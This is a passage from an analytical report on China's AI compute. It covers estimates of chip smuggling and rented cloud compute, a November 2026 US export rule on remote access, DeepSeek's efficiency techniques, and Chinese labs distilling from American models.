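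Leakage probably supplied an even larger share of the compute suited to training big models. Nearly half of the legal imports, measured in H100e, were H20s, which are better at inference than at training, and Chinese chips may not reach their advertised speed. Many of the rented chips are recent Nvidia models in large clusters. Smuggled chips may be less useful than the same number of legally bought ones, because Nvidia would not service a large cluster of them.

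Some of the domestic compute is leakage too. Huawei's chips make up about 700,000 H100e of it. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which wants tighter controls, says the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made nearly three million computing dies that ended up with Huawei. Another Chinese firm, Sophgo, had ordered them as its own. The Huawei chips that Zakaria counts would require about 1.9 million such dies if each of the larger chips contains two, so most of these chips could contain Taiwanese dies.

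Two other estimates support Zakaria's total. Corvino's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* also arrives at 2.8 million H100e, by estimating how much compute China's AI industry needs to train and serve its models. This method involves more guesswork, so the close agreement is partly luck. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there. Without the rented chips, Zakaria's figure is about 9% of the world total.

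In one forecast for 2026, China adds chips equivalent to about 320,000 B300s (roughly 800,000 H100e), with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000 B300-equivalents. About 60% of the total is legally imported H200s, about 25% is Huawei chips made in China, and the rest is smuggled chips and Huawei chips that foreign factories made illegally. The forecast covers one year's additions rather than the whole stock, and it leaves out renting, the largest source in Zakaria's count.

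The H200 part of this forecast now looks much too high. It implied about 480,000 chips, but Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales would be only about 100,000 chips at an assumed price of $25,000 each. If the rest of the forecast was right, China will acquire about 170,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, near the bottom of the forecast's interval. Counting the H200s reportedly held in Hong Kong would raise this figure, but mainland labs do not have them.

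### How many chips smugglers moved

The main smuggling estimates build on CNAS (2025), a paper by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for a Washington think tank. Grunewald and Fist multiplied the likely number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year. They estimated that smugglers brought in 140,000 chips in 2024, with a 90% range from about 20,000 to 800,000. As a check, they searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though the sellers' figures were incomplete and probably unreliable.

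Zakaria used the CNAS figure for 2024 and a similar simulation for 2025. The 2025 estimate rose by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e, because of a single indictment that American prosecutors announced in a case involving the server maker Supermicro.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher total of 660,000 H100e through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two methods. The first starts from chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing outside China and gives 530,000 H100e, assuming that about a quarter of such diversion becomes public. The second estimates sales inside China, as CNAS did, and gives 700,000.

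Epoch AI's figure is probably better, because it draws on evidence from both ends of the trade and assumes that more of the chips were Blackwells. Using it in place of Zakaria's would raise China's total to about three million H100e and leakage's share of that total to 55%. But the three estimates share methods and sources, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

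Two cases make up nearly nine tenths of the diversion on Epoch AI's list:

- Supermicro: The US Justice Department charged several employees with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company that was sending them on to China. Epoch AI estimates that they held about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e. The indictment says explicitly only that $510 million worth reached China, in April and May 2025.
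- Megaspeed: This Singaporean company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 would be about 111,000 H100e. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

Most cases are far smaller. In August 2025, prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two Chinese nationals over exports by their company, ALX Solutions. Epoch AI estimates those exports at about 1,600 H100s.

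Trade statistics provide another way to estimate smuggling, without relying on cases where someone was caught. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. If those servers resembled the ones in the Supermicro case, they would hold about 180,000 H100e. This one route would then account for over a quarter of Epoch AI's central estimate, so a total in the hundreds of thousands is plausible.

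### Why Chinese companies could rent

Renting was lawful because of how BIS defined an export. BIS advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that its export rules did not cover computing power provided over a network, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore let a Chinese engineer log in to a restricted chip without the licence needed to send that chip to China.

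Exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere outside the United States, as BIS guidance confirmed in June 2026. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that this requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule and outlasted it. A Chinese company therefore could not freely stock its own Malaysian data centre with Blackwell chips, but a local operator could buy the chips and rent them to the company.

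The House Select Committee cites reports that ByteDance was using a company called Aolani Cloud to deploy about 36,000 Nvidia B200s in Malaysia, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. Aolani's hardware was worth about $100 million before the deal, so it seems to have been building mainly for ByteDance. The committee also cites a report that Alibaba trained its latest Qwen models in Southeast Asian data centres. Zakaria's estimate includes a ByteDance cluster run by the American company Oracle in Johor, Malaysia, projects by Tencent and Alibaba elsewhere in Southeast Asia, and data centres in the United States and Europe.

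A cluster of 36,000 B200s is large enough to train a frontier model. Each B200 can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If all the chips worked together at one site and ran at a third of peak speed, the cluster could repeat the training of Kimi K2 Thinking in under two days and that of Grok 3 in four to five months.

Delays in sending data between the chips in a cluster slow training, but delays between the cluster and engineers in Beijing do not. Zakaria doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. This doubt is more reasonable for the rented compute as a whole than for a single cluster, since a lab cannot easily combine chips in dozens of data centres into one run. The lab can still use those chips for experiments and inference.

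Nobody outside the industry knows how much compute Chinese companies rent. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a range of 670,000 to nine million H100e. The upper figure is all the American-designed compute that might be available to rent anywhere, minus what American frontier labs use. The lower figure is the total from deals that journalists have reported, and King thinks the true amount is probably close to this. Zakaria's higher figure of about one million includes an allowance for undiscovered deals. Both rely on press reports, and the four big American cloud companies would not tell Zakaria how much they rent to Chinese customers.

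### The rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026 BIS began to restrict renting through an interim final rule. The rule requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies from Macau or countries under an American arms embargo, including China. A company is covered if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of these places. The rule does not regulate cloud services directly. The licence requirement applies worldwide, so it covers data centres in Japan as well as Malaysia. It also applies if an operator already has the chips and later starts using them for Chinese customers.

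Compute is significant above 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), either in one data centre or across several that operate as one. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s or 300 B200s. This is strict compared with the AI Diffusion Rule, which treated up to 26.9 million TPP a year for each recipient as a low amount, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*.

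Even so, 760 H100s running at a third of peak speed could complete a training run as large as Kimi K2 Thinking's in a little over six months. The rule would make it much harder to rent enough compute for a run as large as Grok 3's, which would take more than forty years on the same chips. It would do less to limit inference and small experiments, which a lab can spread across separate data centres.

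A second part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a higher risk that buyers there will divert them. Chips for companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). As Morrison Foerster describe it, the exemption applies only to the licence requirement for these countries, so an American cloud company in Malaysia would still have to monitor how much compute it provides to Chinese customers.

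Data centres that were already providing significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January. The rule also exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. This exemption could matter a great deal to ByteDance, and it may be hard to police because a company can switch the same chips from recommending videos to training a language model.

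### Doubts about enforcement

The rule depends heavily on what suppliers know about their customers. It requires "robust due diligence", including checks on indirect ownership (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). A data-centre operator can easily recognise ByteDance, but may not realise that a small local firm is renting chips on behalf of a Chinese lab. No government has had a reliable count of Chinese rentals, so it will also be hard to tell how far they fall.

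The consequences for existing operators are vague. Those that miss the February deadline "face future export restrictions", which would hurt companies that need more chips more than those that already have enough. Morrison Foerster consider the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable. A bill to give BIS explicit authority over remote access has passed the House of Representatives but not the Senate. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and new licence requirements under the rule, according to Stan.

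The US government may not want to enforce the rule consistently. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it, an unusual arrangement that followed a dispute over Megaspeed. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the Commerce Department was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to the company. President Trump suggested that Commerce might have held back to avoid harming relations with China. Commerce replied that it had begun investigating in 2024 and that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025.

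Chinese labs trained the models they released up to November 2026 while renting was still lawful, and many existing rentals can continue until February 2027. If BIS enforces the rule and approves few licences, the models they train later that year will give the first real evidence of how much the labs depended on rented chips.

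## Efficiency research at DeepSeek and other Chinese labs

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is the best-documented case of a Chinese lab replacing compute with better methods. By DeepSeek's own account, it trained the model on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023, so smuggling and renting do not explain the result. DeepSeek also published most of its methods, so readers can match each one to the hardware limit it was meant to overcome.

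### How V3 saved compute and memory

The largest saving in arithmetic came from a design called mixture of experts. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek, 2024), V3 has 671 billion parameters (the numbers in its weights) but uses only 37 billion of them on each token, which is a word or part of a word. Most layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token. One more expert processes every token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek engineers, reports that training V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters on every token.

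Mixture of experts helps a lab that is short of processing power, but it needs more memory and more communication between chips. The chips still have to hold all 671 billion parameters, and each token must be sent to the chips that hold its experts. If too many tokens go to the same experts, some chips fall behind while others wait. DeepSeek balanced the load by lowering the selection scores of busy experts and raising those of underused ones.

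DeepSeek saved memory by compressing the key-value cache, the data a model stores about earlier tokens so that it does not have to process them again for each new one. V3 uses multi-head latent attention, which stores a compressed version of each token's data and expands it when needed. Its cache takes up 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. A conversation of 100,000 tokens therefore needs about 7 gigabytes instead of 52, on a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller cache also speeds up inference, because chips that generate text often spend more time fetching the cache than calculating with it.

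V3 also did most of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. This halves the memory each number needs and in theory doubles the speed. But 8-bit numbers cover a narrow range, so a single very large value can make the others in its group round to almost zero. DeepSeek limited this error by scaling values in small groups, such as 128 at a time. The H800 also keeps too few digits when it adds long lists of 8-bit products, which caused errors of nearly 2% in one test, so DeepSeek's software moved the running total to more precise circuits after every 128 terms. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of a 16-bit version's.

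The remaining problem was communication between chips. An H800 exchanges data with the other chips in its server at 400 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 for an H100. V3's experts were spread over 64 chips in eight servers, and without careful scheduling the chips would have spent about as long communicating as computing. DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, had the chips compute on one batch of tokens while another was in transit. DeepSeek also limited each token to experts in at most four servers and avoided tensor parallelism, which splits single calculations across chips and needs very fast links. Even so, communication took up as many as 20 of the 132 processing blocks on each chip.

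| Method | Hardware limit | Did US rules cause the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Total arithmetic | Partly, by limiting the number of chips |
| Compressed cache | Size and speed of memory | No, the H800 has the same memory as the H100 |
| 8-bit arithmetic | Total arithmetic and memory | Partly, by limiting the number of chips |
| Scheduling and routing | Links between chips | Yes within a server, no between servers |

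### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 GPUs, using 2.788 million GPU-hours in total. The main training run took 2.664 million of those hours and lasted less than two months. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the total would cost $5.576 million.

DeepSeek states that this figure excludes earlier research and test runs. It also excludes salaries, the price of the chips (about $51 million at an assumed $25,000 each), and the cost of training the R1-series model from which V3 learned some of its reasoning.

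The missing research compute could easily be the largest of these items. If final training took a tenth of DeepSeek's research and development compute, as it did at OpenAI in 2024, the compute behind V3 would have cost about $56 million. It is fair to compare the $5.6 million with the cost of another lab's final training run, but not with that lab's budget.

### The models of 2026

DeepSeek's newer models need less computation per token on long texts, but they are also larger. DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026 and described it in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). On a text of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the operations per token and 10% of the cache that V3.2, from December 2025, needed. It merges the cache entries for neighbouring tokens, and in some layers uses only the most relevant merged entries.

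V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them per token, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. Multiplying the last two numbers by six, a common rule of thumb for estimating training compute, gives about 10²⁵ operations. That is three times as many as for V3 but less than a thirtieth of the estimate for Grok 3. DeepSeek judged that V4-Pro's reasoning was three to six months behind the frontier.

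The smaller Flash models have grown too, from 284 billion parameters in V4-Flash to 552 billion in V4.1-Flash, which was released in September. DeepSeek said that V4.1-Flash was cheaper to run than some flagship models and beat Moonshot's Kimi K3 on several benchmarks, according to China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026). Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026) reported that an October update produced shorter outputs and finished tasks faster. Shorter outputs save inference compute because a model uses roughly the same amount of compute for each token it writes.

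Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a less obvious example of efficiency. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and scaling01 estimated that it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the American frontier when it came out in July. American models also needed less reasoning to reach their answers. scaling01 inferred from remarks by the head of the coding company Cursor that Claude Opus 4.8 has about 1.5 trillion parameters, so Moonshot may have needed a larger model to reach a similar level. But Kimi K3 matched the best American model at writing fast low-level code for AI chips. Models with this skill could take over some of the work that DeepSeek's engineers did on V3.

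On 23 November, Z.AI, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu, announced GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters that it says matches models with two to three trillion parameters. Maier (2026), in *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice*, explains that each token passes through one block of layers twice, so the model does more calculation without storing more weights. Compared with adding layers, this saves memory but not arithmetic, because the second pass takes about as much calculation as the first.

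Z.AI published no benchmark scores for GLM-5.4 itself, only for a test model with 30 billion parameters, as 송 (2026) pointed out in *즈푸 GLM-5.4, 7,500억 파라미터로 2조~3조급 성능 주장…수치는 30B 모델뿐*. Le Fil IA's *Z AI lance GLM-5.4* (2026), an article written by AI agents, gives some of these scores. With about 10% more training compute, the looped version's score rose from 19 to 30 on a mathematics competition but only from 72 to 75 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

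That pattern is plausible, because a second pass gives the model more time to reason but no more room to store facts. The claim about GLM-5.4 is therefore more believable for mathematics and coding than for factual recall. The test does not show that looping is worth a threefold or fourfold increase in parameters, which would require a comparison with larger models. 吕 (2026), in *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出*, reported that Z.AI also planned to release a larger model, GLM-5.5, with about three trillion parameters, in December.

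### Did scarcity cause the savings?

DeepSeek's engineers say export rules affected their work. Zhao and colleagues attribute the H800's slow links to "regulatory compliance" and describe several parts of V3's design as responses to them. They also designed a network that could in theory connect 16,384 chips, but installed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints". If DeepSeek had been able to buy H100s, it would have had less reason to do the work on links than to develop any other method in the table.

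Most of the other ideas began at companies with plenty of chips. Google researchers developed mixture-of-experts language models years before the controls, and Nvidia already offered software for 8-bit training. American labs also had good reasons to save compute, because a more efficient method lets them train a better model or serve more customers with the same chips. *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary from the think tank RAND, cites small American models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku as examples. It also reports a long-run trend in which the compute needed for a given result halves about every eight months.

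V3 is close to that trend when compared with GPT-4. GPT-4 came out 21 months earlier, and at the trend's rate the compute needed to train an equally good model would fall sixfold in that time. A common estimate of GPT-4's training compute, 2 × 10²⁵ operations, is about six times V3's. V3 was also the better model, so DeepSeek was probably somewhat ahead of the trend. DeepSeek looks much further ahead when R1 is compared with OpenAI's o1, which came out only a few months earlier and may have taken ten times as much compute. But Epoch AI, which made that estimate for o1, calls it speculative.

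DeepSeek also had more chips than the size of V3's cluster suggests. RAND notes that DeepSeek had a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100s, which it bought before the controls. These older chips could do about one and a half times as much work in 16-bit arithmetic as the 2,048 H800s. They may have been very useful for experiments, which don't all have to run on the same cluster as the final model.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has called "the embargo on high-end chips" the company's main constraint, according to RAND. This is good evidence that he did not think the shortage helped DeepSeek overall. The shortage may still have prompted particular savings, as theories of induced innovation would predict.

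RAND also argues that if scarcity were good for innovation, start-ups with little compute would lead the field. This is weaker evidence, because start-ups usually also have less money and fewer experienced staff.

Evidence from Chinese research as a whole is also inconclusive. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of Chinese papers on topics such as model compression and memory efficiency rose relative to the number of American ones after the October 2022 controls. But the study compared counts of papers rather than shares of each country's output, so the result could partly reflect growth in Chinese AI research on every topic.

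Scarcity probably explains much of the work on links between chips, and it probably made efficiency a higher priority at DeepSeek. Most of the savings in arithmetic and memory would probably have come anyway, perhaps a little later or from another lab.

### Savings that rivals can use

Even a very large saving may do nothing to close the gap with American labs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that a saving closes a gap only if it helps labs with little compute more than it helps labs with a lot. One way to write the condition is

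$$\text{gap}=\frac{e_R\,C_R}{e_P\,C_P}$$

A lab's effective compute is its compute multiplied by its algorithmic efficiency. If one lab has ten times as much compute as another and both are equally efficient, it has ten times as much effective compute. A method that doubles both labs' efficiency leaves that ratio at ten, while a method that only the compute-poor lab can use reduces it to five. A tenfold gap in compute is realistic, since Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese labs Z.AI and MiniMax combined.

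Published methods mostly fail this test. DeepSeek released V3's weights and much of its code, so American labs could use the same ideas on far more chips. Firms with plenty of compute can also benefit from DeepSeek's models. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) mentions Nvidia's Nemotron as a model trained on DeepSeek's outputs. DeepSeek also borrows from others. V4, for example, uses Muon, a training method other researchers published in 2024.

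DeepSeek could still gain if it learned more from American labs than they learned from it. Epoch AI cites an example from biology, where a small academic team nearly reproduced Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 within seven months, with little public information about how it worked. But DeepSeek publishes its methods while the leading American labs now keep many of theirs secret, which makes it easier for American labs to learn from DeepSeek than the reverse.

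DeepSeek's workarounds for slow links are a partial exception, because a lab with faster links has less need of them. But at most, they make an H800 perform like an H100, and they cannot make up for having 2,048 chips instead of 20,000.

Some of V3's design may favour labs with better hardware. Zhao and colleagues calculated how fast a model like V3 could generate text if communication between chips were the only limit. They got 67 tokens a second on servers connected by an ordinary data-centre network, and about 1,200 on Nvidia's GB200 system, which joins 72 Blackwell chips with very fast links. These are theoretical limits, but they suggest that mixture-of-experts models benefit greatly from hardware that Chinese labs cannot legally buy.

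The compute needed for experiments is another reason to doubt that Chinese labs can find savings faster than their rivals. DeepSeek tests a method on small models, makes a few adjustments at larger scale, and then uses it in a single full training run. This saves compute, but the larger tests still use a lot of it. To check 8-bit training, DeepSeek trained a model with about 230 billion parameters on roughly a trillion tokens, which takes about 4% of the compute used for V3.

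Small tests can also miss problems that appear only in larger models. DeepSeek found that hyper-connections, which widen the path that carries information between layers, often became unstable when it stacked many layers. It had to modify the method before using it in V4. A lab with ten times as much compute can find and fix more of these failures. Copying has not removed the need for experiments either, as Z.AI and MiniMax still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs.

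A shortage of compute may help research by making a lab more willing to try unusual designs, since a failed training run costs less when the run is small. Epoch AI accepts this argument but thinks compute-rich labs probably have the overall advantage in finding new methods. It expects training on the outputs of American models to help Chinese labs more than their own discoveries do, though probably not enough to make up for a tenfold gap in compute.

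Epoch AI's condition applies to the gap between labs, so it matters less to whether a Chinese lab can reach a fixed level of capability. A method that halves the compute needed to build a useful coding assistant or a dangerous cyberweapon brings it within reach of more labs, even if American models stay just as far ahead. Chip controls can therefore preserve a lead without keeping any particular capability out of China for long.

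### Tencent and the case against hardware controls

Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, argued that better software was making chip controls futile. Their main example was Hunyuan-Large, an open-weight model that Tencent released in November 2024. Tencent said it had trained the model on H20 chips, which were still legal to sell to China. The model did better than leading open models such as Llama 3.1 on several benchmarks.

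Tencent used mixture of experts and 16-bit arithmetic, and Microsoft's DeepSpeed software split the model's training data structures across many chips. The chips could also read one another's memory without going through a central processor. The H20's 96 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 on the usual H100, also helped. Gupta and colleagues concluded that if the US government banned one chip, Chinese companies would find ways to use the next one below the threshold.

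They understated how much weaker the H20 is than the H100, putting its performance at three quarters of the H100's. RAND puts the H100's computing performance at 6.7 times the H20's, which is a better guide to training because training depends heavily on arithmetic. By that measure, Tencent would have needed nearly 14,000 H20s to match the arithmetic of DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s. A large company could have afforded this while the H20 was on sale, but it would have had to pay for many more chips and servers and much more electricity.

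The claim that Tencent used H20s also rests on Tencent's own statement. Gupta and colleagues searched its code for signs of the hardware and narrowed the possibilities to recent Nvidia data-centre chips, but they could not tell an H20 from a restricted A100 or H100. They also found that Tencent researchers had used A100s and H100s for other models. If Hunyuan-Large also needed some of those chips, it would partly be a case of leakage or of stockpiling before the controls.

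Tencent trained Hunyuan-Large with software that American labs could also use, on better chips. Google introduced the 16-bit format, and Microsoft wrote DeepSpeed. Tencent's success in training a good model on permitted hardware is a real problem for any rule meant to prevent that, but it is not evidence that software can close the gap with labs that have many more advanced chips.

Gupta and colleagues were right that Chinese labs would keep releasing strong models as the rules tightened. But the H20 did not remain an easy alternative, because first Washington and then Beijing intervened to stop purchases. scaling01's July 2026 comparison of the leading Chinese labs included Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI, but not Tencent. By November Tencent was one of two lead investors in a DeepSeek fundraising that had reached 105.5 billion yuan (about $15 billion), according to 钛媒体's *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？*.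 It was also still seeking Nvidia chips at home and abroad, so better software had not removed its need for better hardware.

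## Distillation from American models

Chinese labs can also save compute through distillation, by training their own models on the outputs of an American company's model. American labs distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Chinese companies' distillation of American models without permission is disputed because OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing models.

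### How a student learns from a teacher

In the original form of the technique, from 2015, the student learns to match the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token. Companies that sell access to closed models mostly keep these probabilities secret. As Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, their customers get only text, so what people now call distillation is really training on synthetic data. For a prompt x and a teacher's answer made up of the tokens y₁ to y_T, the training lowers

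$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_{\text{student}}(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

The sum falls as the student assigns a higher probability to each token of the teacher's answer. A lab would use the same formula to train on web pages or on solutions written by people.

A lab that has the teacher model's weights can use a more efficient method, in which the student writes its own answer and the teacher scores every token. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) contrasts this with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and gets a single reward for the whole attempt. One lab found that the method took about a tenth of the GPU-hours of reinforcement learning and gave better results. Chinese labs can use it with their own models or other open-weight ones, but not with closed American models.

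CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes four ways in which an American model's outputs can enter a Chinese lab's training.

| Use | What the American model does | What the Chinese lab still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | Writes tasks, examples and solutions | Write the prompts, filter the answers and train on them |
| Reasoning traces | Shows the steps that lead to an answer | The same, often with only a summary of the steps |
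| Data cleaning | Finds duplicates, errors and poor text | Collect the raw data and do all of the training |
| Grading | Judges the student's attempts at hard tasks | Build the tasks, generate the attempts and update the student |

In all four cases, the American company runs the teacher on its chips, and the Chinese lab pays for access and trains the student on its own chips. Using the teacher to grade the student's attempts probably saves the lab the least compute, because generating attempts takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning, and Lambert points out that the student has to generate them itself.

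Distillation shifts little computation onto American chips. Suppose a teacher model uses 100 billion parameters for each token it generates. At two operations per parameter, generating 400 billion tokens would take about 8 × 10²² operations, less than 1% of the training compute of DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Chips are less efficient at generating text than at training a model, so the share of chip time would be larger, but still small. Training a student model on those tokens also takes little compute compared with training V4-Pro, which used 33 trillion tokens. Distillation saves a lab compute mainly because the teacher's answers reflect years of training and experiments that the lab did not have to run itself.

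Distillation also replaces work by human experts. American labs spend billions of dollars on companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, which hire experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning. Beren, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, calls this distilling from humans and suspects that Chinese labs distill from models instead because models are far cheaper and nearly as good.

### Evidence of unauthorised distillation

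In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Anthropic does not sell access in China, so the labs used resellers and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Freifeld's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) describes a letter that made a similar accusation against Alibaba, covering 22 April to 5 June 2026.

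Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated the February total at 150 to 400 billion tokens. The table applies his assumption to each company.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Implied tokens | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 290 to 720 billion | Software engineering, long tasks |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 to 325 billion | Coding, use of tools |
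| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion | Coding, use of tools and computers |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.8 billion | Reasoning, grading |

CNAS compares Lambert's total with the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. CNAS says even a third of the total would be larger by "orders of magnitude". A third would be 50 to 133 billion tokens, eight to 21 times as many, which is closer to one order of magnitude. The total was also split very unevenly, and DeepSeek's share would have been smaller than R1's fine-tuning set.

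Lambert expected DeepSeek's use of Claude to have a negligible effect on its next model. He thought the amounts for the other two labs could meaningfully improve their models' post-training, the stages that follow general training on text. For comparison, the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an open American model he worked on, had 20 billion tokens.

DeepSeek may have used other American models much more than Claude. OpenAI told the House Select Committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its models' reasoning.

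The evidence on MiniMax is the most detailed because Anthropic noticed MiniMax's distillation campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours, evidently because it thought distilling from a newer model was worthwhile.

The NSA, CISA and FBI made the broadest official accusation in September 2026, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They said that Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy rather than a supplement to it.

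Some of the advisory's dates conflict with the models' release dates. It lists the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after mid-2025. V3 and R1 themselves came out early in that period, in December 2024 and January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, but that wouldn't explain why the list includes models released after the period ended.

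The agencies also call V3's well-known $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation. The fees for such data would be small, about $100,000 for a set as large as R1's fine-tuning data at an assumed $15 per million tokens. The objection is stronger if the missing cost is what American companies spent building the teacher models.

Chinese researchers have described some of their distillation openly. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In one November 2024 paper, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had another OpenAI model translate them. This gave the team 10,750 examples in two languages to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In 2025 Alibaba's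 own researchers reported using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models.

A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation was attractive because a lab can keep a good answer from an expensive query and train on it more than once. The documents show that the practice is widespread in China but contain little information about its effect on the best Chinese models. Most of the worked examples are small academic projects or concern minor models.

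### Experiments on what distillation adds

Early experiments made distillation look weak. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But the models had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style without its accuracy. On benchmarks of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, they did no better than before the training, and sometimes worse.

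Copying a narrow skill worked much better than copying broad ability. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write about 6,000 questions and answers similar to those in one factual benchmark, and a student model trained on them came close to ChatGPT's score on it. Starting from a better base model improved broad ability far more than adding ChatGPT data did.

These results are a poor guide to what Chinese labs can do today. The largest dataset was a thousandth the size of Lambert's low estimate for the three labs, and ChatGPT did not produce long reasoning traces in 2023. Reasoning proved much easier to pass on. In 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned several Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs, and Epoch AI compares their scores with R1's on competition mathematics (AIME and MATH) and graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond).

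| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

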